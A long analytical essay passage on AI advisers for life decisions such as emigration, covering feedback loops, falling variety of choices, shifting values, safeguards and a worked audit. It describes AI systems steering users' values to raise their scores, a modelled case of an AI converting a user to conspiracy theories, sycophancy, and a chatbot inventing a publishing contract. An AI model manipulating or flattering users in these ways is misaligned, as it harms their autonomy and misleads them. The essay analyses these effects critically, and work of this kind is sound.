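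Entropy also depends on how finely the operator divides the paths. Suppose the 40% who moved abroad in the earlier group had spread evenly over ten cities, while the 60% who moved abroad in the later group all went to Toronto. If each city counts as a separate path, entropy falls from 2.89 bits to 1.30, and the effective number of paths falls from 7.4 to 2.5. An operator that recorded only "abroad" would miss most of this change.

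Entropy for the whole population can also hide a split between groups. For example, half of women and half of men might choose a flexible job over a promotion without advice. An adviser with the bias that Born and colleagues found might then persuade 80% of women to take the flexible job and 80% of men to seek the promotion. People would still divide evenly overall, so entropy would stay at 1 bit, but within each sex it would fall to 0.72 bits. The operator should calculate entropy within groups as well as overall, and check what share of each group chooses each option.

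The measures also show how each person can consider more options while the population grows more alike. Suppose that without an adviser, each nurse considers the two cities her colleagues know, and nurses on different wards know different cities, so together they consider 12. The adviser then shows every nurse the same five. Each nurse has more than doubled her options, and she would reasonably say in a survey that the adviser had broadened her search. But the nurses as a group now consider five cities instead of 12. The Danish job website probably had a similar effect, since people with similar backgrounds saw similar suggestions.

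An invented option can have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the nurses on each of the original three paths took one new path instead, entropy would rise from 1.56 to 1.97 bits and the effective number of paths from 2.9 to 3.9. This would happen even if the adviser had suggested the new path to all of them.

### Whether a fall in variety is a loss

If only 10% of nurses leave nursing instead of 25%, the number of reports on that path falls from 250 to 100 for every 1,000 nurses. With a standard deviation of 2, the typical error in the average rating rises from 0.13 to 0.20 points. This loss of precision is modest, but it would be worse for smaller groups such as nurses over 50. If nobody leaves, the developer learns nothing about how leaving turns out, and a mistaken warning against it can go uncorrected for years. A nurse who is thinking of becoming a carpenter also can no longer find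 a former colleague who did.

Shared errors are a separate problem. Suppose that every year 1,000 nurses each ask a different friend whether to move, and each friend has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. About 200 nurses then get bad advice each year. A single adviser that is wrong 15% of the time is better for each nurse, but if it gives them all the same answer, all 1,000 get bad advice in 15 years out of 100, and none do in the other years.

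The average number of nurses who get bad advice falls from 200 to 150. The single adviser is the better choice if each mistake does the same harm however many others make it, but may be worse if harm grows faster than the number of mistakes, for example because the nurses crowd into the same city. If harm grows with the square of the number of mistakes, the friends' mistakes do about 200², or 40,000, units of harm in a typical year, while the adviser's do an average of 0.15 × 1,000², or 150,000, nearly four times as much.

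Asking several sources also protects people less if those sources make the same mistakes. A nurse who follows the majority of three independent friends gets bad advice only about 10% of the time, compared with 15% from the single adviser. Three chatbots that make the same mistakes would still be wrong 15% of the time. The audits suggest that current models share some mistakes. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated pay for AI jobs by more than they did for similar jobs, although the size of the difference varied about fourfold. Jeripity Venkata found almost the same individualist lean in Claude and GPT-5.4, which come from different companies. Competing chatbots may therefore give less varied advice than one would expect from the number of companies.

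The main counterargument is that people may converge because they are choosing better. If many nurses had been leaving for a career with poor prospects only because they hadn't seen the figures, an adviser that showed them the figures would reduce the variety of their choices and improve their lives. Chaney and colleagues accept that some homogenization is a sign that a recommender has learned real patterns, and their ideal recommender also produced some. On this view, similarity is harmful only when it exceeds what people's own interests would produce.

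That view seems right for the people who take the advice, but a path's popularity alone can't show that they chose well. In the simulations for *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), the popularity of the same item varied widely between runs because faulty recommendations had fed back into the training data. A few early reports could likewise make a path the standard recommendation. A developer can check for this by training several versions of the adviser on different random samples of its earliest data and comparing their recommendations. If some favour Toronto and others Dublin, the preference probably reflects luck. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence that the advice is sound, since an error throughout the data would affect every version.

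A developer of an emigration adviser has no ideal recommender for comparison, but it can use the randomised groups again. If people who were offered the adviser took less varied paths and later rated their lives higher than those who were not, convergence probably helped them. Some of the higher ratings should come from people who never saw a predicted number, because seeing one could have raised a person's rating. If the people offered the adviser took less varied paths but didn't rate their lives higher, they resemble Chaney and colleagues' simulated users, who grew more alike and gained nothing.

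## Deciding which values the adviser should serve when it changes them

Higher life ratings among people with access to an adviser suggest that it helped them, but the ratings depend on what people value at the time. By the time Ana rates her life, the move has changed what she cares about, and the adviser may have contributed to the change. The developer has to decide how much weight to give the values she held when she asked for advice and how much to give those she holds when she answers the survey. Training the adviser only to be accurate doesn't avoid this decision, because it makes accuracy the adviser's only aim, which few users would choose.

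### Two ways to be accurate

An adviser's error can fall because the developer has learned more about people, or because people have changed to fit the predictions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate these two effects. Write φ for the version now in use, θ for a possible replacement, and R(θ, D(φ)) for the replacement's average loss on the data people produce under the current version. Then:

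R(θ, D(θ)) = R(θ, D(φ)) + [R(θ, D(θ)) − R(θ, D(φ))]

The left side is the replacement's loss once people use it. The first term on the right, the learning part, measures how well the replacement fits people as they are now. The bracket, the steering part, is the change in loss caused by people's responses to the replacement. The equation is true by definition, since two terms cancel, but it shows that changing people can lower the loss as effectively as understanding them.

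Suppose nurses who emigrate rate their lives at 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and nurses who stay average 6, with a standard deviation of 1. Half of them emigrate. An adviser that predicts both averages exactly has an average squared error of 4 for emigrants and 1 for the others, or 2.5 overall. Now suppose a new version makes the same predictions but words its answers so discouragingly that everyone stays. The learning part of its error is still 2.5, the steering part is −1.5, and its error in use is 1. The error has fallen by 60% although the predictions are no better. If the nurses it discouraged would have averaged 7 abroad, the average rating across all the nurses has also fallen, from 6.5 to 6.

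Whether a developer ends up with the discouraging version depends on how it chooses between versions. Fitting a model to past data minimises only the learning part of the error, so any steering is a side effect. But a developer who tests several versions on random groups of users and keeps the one with the lowest error minimises the whole sum, and would unintentionally pick the discouraging version. Randomised tests are a good way to measure an adviser's influence, but a developer shouldn't use them to select for accuracy alone.

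### How far an adviser can move people

A developer can gain little from steering if its adviser hardly affects anyone. Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to move people its *performative power*. For every change the firm could make to its system, they take the distance each person's outcome would move, average it over everyone, and then find the change with the largest average:

performative power = the largest value, over all possible changes, of the average distance between a person's outcome now and their outcome after the change

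In the earlier example, an adviser changed the decisions of 3% of nurses, so its performative power over emigration is at least 3 percentage points. This measure counts changes in both directions, so a trial that compares only total uptake can underestimate it.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the possible gain from steering is at most a constant times performative power. In their market model, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase it, and alternatives to the service reduce it. Two firms with identical services have none. But the model covers people who change their records to get a better prediction, as a job applicant might reword a CV, and not people whose values shift during a conversation. Competition may therefore protect Ana much less, especially if both chatbots lean the same way.

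The measurements of performative power come from online platforms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe search experiments in which consistently ranking the top result lower changed its traffic by as much as 66%. Clicking on a different link takes no extra effort, so these results are weak evidence about emigration, for which nobody has measured performative power.

### One decision under different aims

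Suppose Ana's life in Porto would score 6 out of 10 by her present values and 6 by her later ones. Moving to Toronto would score 4 by her present values and 9 by her later ones, but 2 of those 9 points would exist only because the adviser told her the move would go well.

| What the adviser serves | Staying | Going | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | 6 | 4 | Stay |
| Predicted post-experience values | 6 | 9 | Go |
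| Equal mix, counting the 2 points | 6 | 6.5 | Go |
| Equal mix, leaving out the 2 points | 6 | 5.5 | Stay |
| Values she would have formed in Toronto without the prediction | 6 | 7 | Go |
| Values she would have had if the adviser did not exist | 6 | 4 | Stay |

The last two rows are both ways of serving the values Ana would have formed without the advice. In one, she moves anyway but never reads a prediction. In the other, she lives as she would have without an adviser, and since she was leaning towards Porto, she keeps her present values. A developer who adopts this aim has to say which version they mean.

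The equal weights are also a choice. If the future Ana's share of the weight is w, going scores 4 + 5w with the 2 points and 4 + 3w without them. Going therefore beats staying when w is above 0.4 if the 2 points count, and when w is above two-thirds if they don't. Between those values, the recommendation depends on whether the adviser may count satisfaction that it produced.

A good reason to leave out the 2 points is that the adviser could have encouraged her to stay instead. If being told that Porto would go well also added 2 points to her later rating there, staying would average 7 and going 6.5. Staying is half a point better whether the adviser encourages both options or neither, so going averages higher only because the adviser encouraged it alone. Encouragement may do less for a life she already knows, but staying would still average higher if encouragement added more than one point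 to her later rating.

A single number probably couldn't add two points. In the experiments with sitcoms and jokes, b was at most about 0.35, so even adding the one point needed to change which option comes out ahead at equal weights would take a prediction about three points higher. The problem is more realistic when the options are closer, or when Ana talks to the adviser every week.

### Pettigrew's weighted mix

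The best-developed defence of a weighted mix is Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self decides on behalf of them all. His *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) applies this idea to nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew gives an example in which this test fails. Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but her later gladness is a bad reason to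 conceive now.

Asking people both before and afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. Pettigrew compares two people deciding whether to adopt, who each give three-quarters of the weight to their present self and a quarter to their future self.

| | Happy parent: child-free | Happy parent: parent | Unhappy parent: child-free | Unhappy parent: parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before deciding | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
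| Value after adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| Weighted value when deciding | 12 | 38 | 120 | 99 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but after adopting they value both lives very little. If they stay child-free, they keep their earlier values, so the child-free life keeps its value of 120 and is the better choice. The happy parent starts out preferring to be child-free, but the weighted mix of their values favours adoption. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if the weighted values favour it both before and after the decision.

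Pettigrew doesn't fix the weights, but holds that people should normally give some to every self unless its values are morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a self that made sacrifices or that the decision affects most, and may give less to a future self they hardly recognise.

A large enough future value determines the result under almost any weights. The happy parent should adopt as long as the future self gets more than one-thirtieth of the weight. If an adviser could make people intensely glad of whatever it recommended, its recommendations would pass nearly every weighted test. A weighted mix therefore still rewards steering unless the developer first excludes the satisfaction that the advice produced from the calculation.

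The weights should come from Ana. Pettigrew thinks that if someone hasn't set any, the nudger needs strong evidence of how she would set them. An adviser can ask Ana, but it should ask early, because her answer at the end of a long conversation might reflect a passing effect of that conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found a shift towards personal concerns after non-directive chats. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a values questionnaire, compared with people who only read fixed text, and it had nearly gone by the next task. The adviser could ask before the conversation and again a week later.

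### What happens when a system pursues each aim

Training a system to pursue an aim is harder than choosing an aim for one recommendation, because the system can raise its score by changing the values that determine it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting a person's reward function, the rule that scores each outcome, change over time and in response to the AI. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best under every set of values the person could come to have.

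In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, and the system loses 100 points, but he then becomes a believer and gives it 100 points each time. If the system maximises Bob's total moment-by-moment satisfaction over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him. The same would be true of an emigration adviser that unsettled Ana for a month and then received years of good ratings from her.

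Carroll and colleagues compared eight aims and found a flaw in each. The ones closest to Ana's options fail as follows:

- **Initial values.** Ignoring later values seems to remove any reason to influence them, but it can keep people as they are after they have good reason to change. It can also push them into a life they will hate. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. A system serving only his initial ambition would urge him into poetry and keep him there.
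- **Final values.** Judging everything by the person's last evaluation gives the system a free hand, because any influence counts as good if she approves of it in the end. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chatbots similar to this, since people compare answers after reading them.
- **Values without the system.** This avoids fixing people in place, but it gives up any improvement that the AI could have made to their values. It can still push Derek into poetry.

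Shortening the adviser's planning horizon may make it flatter people instead of reshaping their values. An adviser that seeks approval only for the current conversation has no time to change anyone's values, but it may flatter them to get that approval. If it seeks high ratings three years later, it has less reason to flatter people and more reason to reshape their values.

The most cautious of the eight aims allows the AI to act only in ways that are at least as good as having no AI, judged by every set of values the person could come to have. Recommending Toronto would fail this test, because it scores 4 against 6 by Ana's present values. The adviser could still tell her about a better-paid contract for the move she is already planning. In many situations, though, the AI would be allowed only to do nothing, which Carroll and colleagues see as a reason to ask whether anyone should build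 the system.

These small, invented examples prove that each aim can fail, but not how often. The model also assumes that the developer knows how people's values will change. The researchers argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends through changes in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should count.

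### Whether an adviser can make the choice rational

Villiger is less hopeful. His argument that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational comes in several steps.

The first difficulty is comparing different people's ratings. In the standard theory of rational choice, the numbers for how much people value outcomes have no natural zero or unit. Two thermometers with unknown scales can be compared only if both have measured the same two things, such as freezing and boiling water. Villiger thinks that people's values have no equivalent shared reference points. Verbal ratings such as "rather liked" are easier to collect but imprecise. Learning from what people chose doesn't help, because they also chose without knowing what the transition would be worth to them.

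Adding personal data doesn't solve this. Suppose the adviser reads Ana's emails. It could apply a pattern from other emigrants, for example that people who write often to their parents are less happy abroad, but the prediction would then rest on other people's values. Or it could use a pattern from her own life, such as her tendency to enjoy whatever she writes about warmly. That pattern would reflect her values, but it would come from experiences other than emigration. Even a perfect prediction of her values before and after moving would not show how much weight each set should get, which is a moral question.

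The best reply is that rational choice doesn't require this much. Villiger accepts that ordinary decisions can be rational despite approximation, ignorance and some mistaken beliefs. As with the mystery box, other people's reports can be reason enough. Developers could also make ratings more comparable by asking emigrants and people considering a move to rate the same familiar events, such as a week of flu or a pay rise, although emigrating may also change how people rate those events.

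The reply does not determine the weights, but an adviser can still tell Ana that going is better only if her future self gets more than two-thirds of the weight. That leaves her a narrower question to answer. Villiger's conclusion is therefore a strong objection to an adviser that names one best option, but a much weaker one to an adviser that shows what the decision depends on.

Villiger's discussion of hard choices gives another reason not to name a winner. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he argues that two careers can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A person can then give herself a new reason for one by committing to it. An AI that learns from behaviour cannot distinguish this commitment from a preference she already had. It might report that Ana prefers Toronto by half a point when her choice was still open. Villiger thinks a chatbot can help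 by prompting her to reflect, as long as she recognises any reason it suggests as her own.

### Whether she is choosing at all

Ji worries less about whether the advice is correct than about how it affects people's ability to choose. He opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised the poems, then invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place to sign it. When nobody came, the guard printed more than 500 pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. Ji thinks accurate systems can cause a subtler version of the same harm. By ranking paths and presenting one as realistic, they can make a future feel like a person's own choice before she has tested it or properly considered what she would give up.

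Ji says such systems should disclose the values they assume and the limits of their knowledge, and should take into account how much support a person has and how well that person could withstand a mistake. Ji also says their operators should help people return to paths that bad advice closed off.

The paper offers arguments and cases but no measurements, so it doesn't show that AI users choose less deliberately than they otherwise would. Many people drift into emigration or parenthood without any technology, and Ji concedes that a life someone drifted into may turn out well. An adviser can also make people more deliberate by suggesting a path they hadn't listed, as in the MIT trial. Ji argues that the danger is greatest for people with few trusted guides, but they may also gain the most. If nobody in Ana's family has left Porto, an adviser may be her only source of information about visas.

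An operator could test Ji's claim by giving a randomly chosen group access to the adviser. A month later, it could ask everyone, with or without access, to name their alternatives, the best argument against their plan, and what would change their mind. If people with access gave poorer answers, Ji would be right about that adviser, even if their choices worked out well.

### Parents, friends and books

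The strongest objection to this concern is that nobody forms values alone. Ana's mother may have taught her that family comes first, a friend's letters may have made Toronto sound exciting, and a novel may have made her want to leave. Nobody proposes giving her wish to leave less weight because it came from a novel.

Pettigrew accepts that people's values are never entirely their own work. He also notes that a government nudging him into parenthood would pass a common test of autonomy, whether someone endorses their values on reflection, because he would endorse being a parent afterwards. He objects to such nudging because a government, or any actor with great power over people's lives, should not shape their ends, for the same reason that it should not put party propaganda in schools. On this view, a friend and an adviser differ partly in performative power. A small emigration service that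 changes 3% of decisions is closer to a persuasive friend than to a government.

Ji answers that parents, schools and stories influence people slowly and in conflicting ways, which leaves time to test an idea and reject it. An AI system can compress these influences into one quick, coherent plan. This contrast seems right for a single chatbot conversation, but less so for religions. They have given millions of people consistent advice about marriage and children for centuries, so reaching many people is not new in itself.

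Learning from the results at scale is much newer. A mother who persuades her daughter to have children sees how it turns out once or twice. A company with 13,000 users considering emigration can test two wordings, reliably detect which one raises the share who emigrate from 20% to 22%, and then use it for everyone. It can repeat this every few months without anyone deciding that more people ought to emigrate. Advertisers have long done the same for small purchases, but an adviser could do it in private conversations about whether to have a child.

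The adviser can also reduce the evidence against its own advice by persuading people to follow it. If Ana's mother tells her she'll be glad to have had children, Ana can ask an aunt who ignored the same advice. But if nearly everyone consults the same adviser, Ana will have fewer people like her aunt to ask. The case for subtracting the adviser's effect but not the novel's is that the adviser, unlike a novelist, uses ratings it has influenced as evidence for its next recommendation.

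Asking people whether they feel manipulated won't reliably detect the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes a rubric for spotting when an AI has distorted someone's values. It excludes genuine moral learning, in which a person reflects on a new view and feels that it is authentically hers. The distinction is sensible, but a person may feel the same way after an adviser has steered her very successfully.

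### When steering on purpose is justified

Influence is not necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In their example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he first talks to a therapy chatbot, and a chatbot that served only his initial values would encourage those patterns. Even non-directive chats temporarily shifted people's values, which shows that an adviser cannot avoid influencing the people who talk to it. If some influence is inevitable, it seems perverse not to choose the kind that improves people's lives.

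The 2 points in Ana's case are an example. If believing that the first winter will pass makes it easier to get through, then her life in Toronto really is better, and an adviser that withheld encouragement would sacrifice her well-being for cleaner data. The developer can avoid this by having the adviser leave the 2 points out when it compares Toronto with Porto, then encourage her in whichever city she chooses. Her rating would still not be independent evidence for advising the next nurse.

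Steering people towards one option is harder to defend because correcting a choice requires a standard of correctness, as Hausman (2022) notes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. Thaler and Sunstein use the preferences people would have if they reasoned without error, but behavioural economists find that people have no stable underlying ranking of options. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that people's own judgement is an ambiguous test when they would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself produces their later preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach the same view of transformative decisions. They suggest that measures of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether people can compare such different goods.

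Welfare can settle some cases. Suppose a recruitment agency offers nurses like Ana a contract that leaves most of them in debt and unable to change employer. This debt is bad by Ana's present values and by almost any values she might form abroad, so an adviser can firmly discourage her from signing. It should tell her that it is doing so and why, which also lets her say if her own contract is different. The evidence of harm comes from bank balances and employment records, which the adviser's optimism cannot easily change.

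People who have children and people who don't may both end up glad, judging by different values. A developer could find that parents report more meaning in their lives and train the adviser to encourage having children. But childless people might report more freedom, and the adviser would be giving everyone who asked the developer's own judgement that meaning matters more. Someone who shares that judgement could reasonably ask for an adviser that argues for it, as people seek out priests or like-minded friends, but most users of a general chatbot haven't asked for that.

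## Choosing safeguards and deciding when to stop

After choosing an aim, an operator still has to keep the adviser from accidentally steering people and distorting its own evidence. Some safeguards change what people like Ana see, and others change what the next version learns from. Neither can replace the other, because a well-worded adviser can still learn from distorted reports, and accurate data don't help someone who has already read a misleading answer.

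### Changing what the person sees

#### Presenting the options evenly

An adviser that describes Toronto in ten lines and Porto in one is recommending Toronto, even if it adds that the choice is hers. Giving both options the same space and the same mix of good and bad outcomes removes that bias but not the adviser's influence. In the MIT trial, meeting both older selves changed people's choices, though in opposite directions, so balanced presentation does more to keep total uptake steady than to keep any one person's decision from being swayed.

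There is also no good evidence that an avatar of their older self helps people think. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured how torn people felt and how much control they felt they had, and neither changed significantly more in any avatar group than among people who had thought alone. Participants valued the older self's account of achievements and purpose more than its realistic face, so a developer could probably leave out the aged portrait and the cloned voice without losing much.

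Balanced presentation also requires reports from nurses who considered emigrating but stayed, which a developer who surveys only emigrants won't have. It can mislead when a contract leaves most nurses in debt, because the contract's advantages then don't deserve equal space.

#### Giving a range and the reasons people differ

If the adviser gives Ana only the average rating of 7, she may anchor on it and not see how much nurses differ. The developer also has to choose the right range to show her. With 400 reports and a standard deviation of 2, it knows the average to within about 0.2 points, but roughly one nurse in six still rates her life below 5. If the adviser says "6.8 to 7.2", Ana may think her own rating would fall in that range. It would be better to say that about two-thirds of nurses like her gave ratings between 5 and 9, and that those with relatives in the city or a mentor at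 work tended to be near the top. She can then find out whether the hospital would give her a mentor.

The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. In the sitcom experiments, a predicted rating influenced people much less when they read that the system was in its early stages, which suggests that admitting uncertainty weakens anchoring. But the experiments tested a warning rather than a range, and someone who already wants to go can anchor on the 9. Giving reasons also leaves less data behind each average. Splitting 400 reports by relatives, mentor and speciality gives eight groups of about 50, and each group's average is typically off by 0.28.

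#### Helping the person reason

Cheng and colleagues pair each way of using a chatbot as an oracle with an alternative that leaves the judgement to the user. For Ana, the pairs might look like this.

| Ana's task | The adviser decides | The adviser helps her decide |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding other people | Interpreter: tells her that her mother is hiding how upset she is | Contextualizer: lists several things her mother's silence could mean |
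| Judging what is right | Evaluator: tells her that going isn't selfish | Deliberator: explains how different people might see it |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: tells her to take the job | Strategist: sets out options and consequences without picking one |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: writes her resignation letter | Editor: improves the letter she drafted |

Developers can shift chatbots towards the last column. When Cheng and colleagues took prompts that had drawn a verdict and added a note that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, every model they tested gave fewer verdicts. Telling a model only to consider the user's long-term goals was not enough. When asked to guess what the user wanted, three commercial models said "a fast answer" in 49% to 58% of cases, while four small open-weight models did so in at most 8%. The researchers also retrained the small models on 6,821 pairs of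 answers in which the answer without a verdict was marked as the better one. This worked about as well as the added note.

Automatic quality scores fell most for the models that gave the fewest verdicts. When 200 crowdworkers compared answers, they preferred the ones with verdicts, but chose the others when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. An operator that tunes its adviser on users' immediate approval would therefore train away the safeguard of giving fewer verdicts. Of the 52 people who donated their chat histories, 24 preferred an equal balance of direction and support, 22 leaned towards reaching their own conclusions and six towards being told what to do.

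A language model judged whether answers contained verdicts, and the researchers did not follow anyone's decisions, so the effect on uptake is unknown.

People ask AI for verdicts partly because of what they believe about it. In another experiment by the same team, 520 people discussed a pending decision with a chatbot, but some of them thought it was another participant. Requests for a verdict or a script made up 20% of messages from people who knew they were talking to an AI and 11% from those who thought they were talking to a human. The disguised chatbot may have written differently, which could explain part of the gap. Still, an employment service might get fewer requests for verdicts if a human counsellor went through the same information with clients.

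### Changing what the next version learns from

#### Labelling reports by whether the person was advised

A developer needs labels to separate reports that the adviser may have influenced from those it didn't. Ana's survey record should show whether she consulted the adviser, which version she used, what prediction she read and which way she was leaning beforehand. If ratings fall equally among advised and unadvised nurses, rising rents are a more likely cause than the predictions. Unlike an access lottery, labels don't make the two groups comparable.

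The labels should come from usage logs, with consent, because memory is unreliable. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent way of using a chatbot. Some labeling errors are tolerable, though. Suppose 230 nurses emigrate, 69 of them after consulting the adviser, and a third of the 69 don't mention it. Of the 184 reports labeled "unadvised", 23 would then be mislabeled. If advice raised ratings by 0.4, the average for those 184 reports would be only 0.05 too high.

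Privacy is a larger concern, because the operator would keep a record for years that a named person once asked whether to leave a job or have a child. A different problem for a general chatbot is that what emigrants write online isn't labeled to show whether AI advised them.

#### Keeping data from before the adviser

Reports from before launch are the only ones the AI adviser cannot have influenced, and nobody can collect them afterwards. A developer should store a copy before the first user arrives. These reports will become outdated, though, so they cannot simply replace newer data.

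Hardt worked out how mixing in fresh text affects language models trained partly on their own output. Each new training set combines text from a source the model hasn't affected with text the current model wrote. If the fresh share is a fifth, each round removes a fifth of the remaining error, so even a small constant share eventually corrects the model. With no fresh text, the error never shrinks. The fresh share can fall over time, but not too quickly. If it falls from a half to a third to a quarter and so on, the error still disappears. If it starts at a half and halves every round, about 29% of the original error remains permanently.

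Keeping all earlier data slows the correction, because old text made by the model preserves the early error. Suppose the first version for nurses is based on 1,000 unrepresentative reports and predicts 8 when the right figure is 6. Each round adds 500 reports from unadvised nurses, who average 6, and 500 from advised nurses, who report exactly the figure they read.

| Retrainings | Prediction, training on the latest round only | Prediction, training on all reports so far |
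|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 7.09 |

The worst case here is b = 1, when advised nurses just repeat the prediction. With s = 4 and b = 0.4, retraining only on advised reports settles at 6.67. If half the reports are unadvised, it settles at 6.25.

A developer should keep the reports from before launch and give less weight to reports made under old versions. But the older data may include people whom the current version would deter from a transition, which is a reason to pool all versions. If each report is labeled with its version, the developer can keep old reports for the groups the current version deters and drop them for other groups.

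Hardt's fresh source also stays the same, whereas Toronto changes, so a steady supply of new reports from people who were not advised is more useful than an archive. That supply runs out as the adviser becomes popular. The operator then has to create one, for instance by giving neutral advice to a few people chosen at random.

#### Using several independent advisers

If three advisers are each wrong 15% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Advisers that start out different can become alike by training on the same emigrants' reports, so each would need its own respondents.

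Dividing 230 reports among three advisers makes each one less precise, because each gets only about 77 reports and the typical error in the average rises from 0.13 to 0.23. Ana could also go from one adviser to the next until she hears what she wants. I would still accept these drawbacks for a national employment service, where one shared mistake could affect a whole profession.

#### Not retraining on outcomes

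The simplest safeguard is to stop feeding users' reports back into the model. This breaks the feedback loop, but the adviser still influences people and gradually goes out of date. In the earlier example, where s fell by 0.1 every round, the retrained adviser stayed about 0.17 too optimistic. An adviser frozen at its stable point is only 0.1 too optimistic after three years, but 0.2 after six and 0.5 after fifteen. Freezing also preserves any mistaken warning.

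A developer could instead freeze the part of the model that predicts ratings and keep updating facts that the model's advice barely affects, such as visa rules and pay scales. This seems a sensible default for an operator that can't yet measure b.

### What developers and regulators do

Anthropic used its study of personal guidance to change later models. Claude was more sycophantic when users pushed back (18% of conversations, versus 9% otherwise), and they pushed back most often about relationships. The company used the patterns of pushback to invent training scenarios, had Claude write two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against its written principles. It then tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Many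 things change between models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the drop.

This retrains the adviser on how people talk to it, which can make its answers franker. Because the training includes no data on how people's lives turn out, it cannot show that a frank answer was wrong about Toronto.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises it around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The models should also approach questions objectively by default and not adopt a perspective merely because they guess the user would like to hear it. OpenAI says its models do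 not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that bears on post-experience values. Under this passage, the model may raise consequences that a user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it must not treat its forecast of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. So an adviser that expects Ana to be glad in three years that she moved to Toronto shouldn't act as if she had already agreed to go. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases, and Ana's case is a hard one. Even if a model followed the Model Spec perfectly, OpenAI still wouldn't know how many of its users had emigrated.

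The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest to imposing a legal duty to watch for such effects. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor how they perform in use. But the high-risk list covers systems such as those employers use to select staff or authorities use to examine visa applications, and a nurse asking a chatbot about her own life doesn't fit easily. An adviser whose gloomy predictions all come true also might not count as biased. Operators will need legal advice in each country where they have users, since rules on employment services or consumer protection may add duties.

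### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an operator has run an AI emigration adviser for six years, retrained it twice, and offered access by lottery. Each year the lottery includes 4,000 younger nurses and 1,000 in their late forties. The operator wrote down its rules for changing or stopping the adviser before looking at any results, because once results are known, it is easy to choose a rule they will pass. If no rule applies, the adviser continues unchanged.

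| Measure | Change the design | Suspend retraining | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback coefficient, b | Above 0.2 | 95% interval reaches 1 | Nobody can measure b and ratings are getting worse |
| Fall in any group's uptake, compared with nurses not offered access | Above 10%, with no documented harm to justify it | Above 25%, with no documented harm | Nobody can follow up that group |
| Effective number of paths | Down by over 10%, with no rise in ratings | Any path has fewer than 100 reports a year | Not used alone |
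| Average rating of everyone offered access, movers and stayers together | Lower by any detectable amount | Lower by 0.2 | Lower by 0.3 |

#### b is 0.4: change the design

The predictions of the three versions give a b of 0.4. Rising rents could have produced the same figure, so the operator also ran the disclosure experiment, using two true averages one point apart. The groups had about 390 people each, and their average ratings differed by 0.4, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.68.

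The whole interval for b is below 1, so retraining should settle and can continue without a penalty on large predictions. But when b is 0.4, 40% of any prediction error doesn't show up in reports from nurses who received advice. The operator therefore replaces the single score with a range and reasons, and checks accuracy only against reports from unadvised nurses.

#### Uptake is down 90% in one group: suspend retraining there

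Among nurses in their late forties, 50% of those not offered the adviser emigrated, compared with 5% of those offered it. A change in visa rules would have affected both groups, so the adviser caused the difference.

A 90% fall in the number of nurses who go would be good if the adviser had warned them off a contract that left most nurses in debt. But here the warning rests on an average rating of 4 from the few who went anyway, many of them because they had lost their jobs, and more reports like theirs wouldn't make it more reliable. The operator therefore stops retraining on this group's reports, removes the warning and the predicted rating at once, and tells these nurses that too few people like them have reported.

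With that decision, if the average rating really is 4, hundreds more nurses a year will move to lives they rate poorly before the first reports arrive. As an early sign, the operator can count how many come home within a year. After three years, 500 reports would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.2 points, and the operator could bring back a warning if the evidence supported it.

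The operator may be able to decide sooner from the ratings of the whole group if the lottery has run long enough. Suppose nurses who stay give an average rating of 5.5. Without the adviser, half of the nurses go and their ratings average 6, so the whole group averages 5.75. With the adviser, 5% go and their ratings average 4, so the whole group averages about 5.4. The gap of just over 0.3 meets the rule for withdrawal, and the operator needs about 600 nurses in each half of the lottery to detect it. The operator would then withdraw the adviser for nurses in their late forties and keep it for the others.

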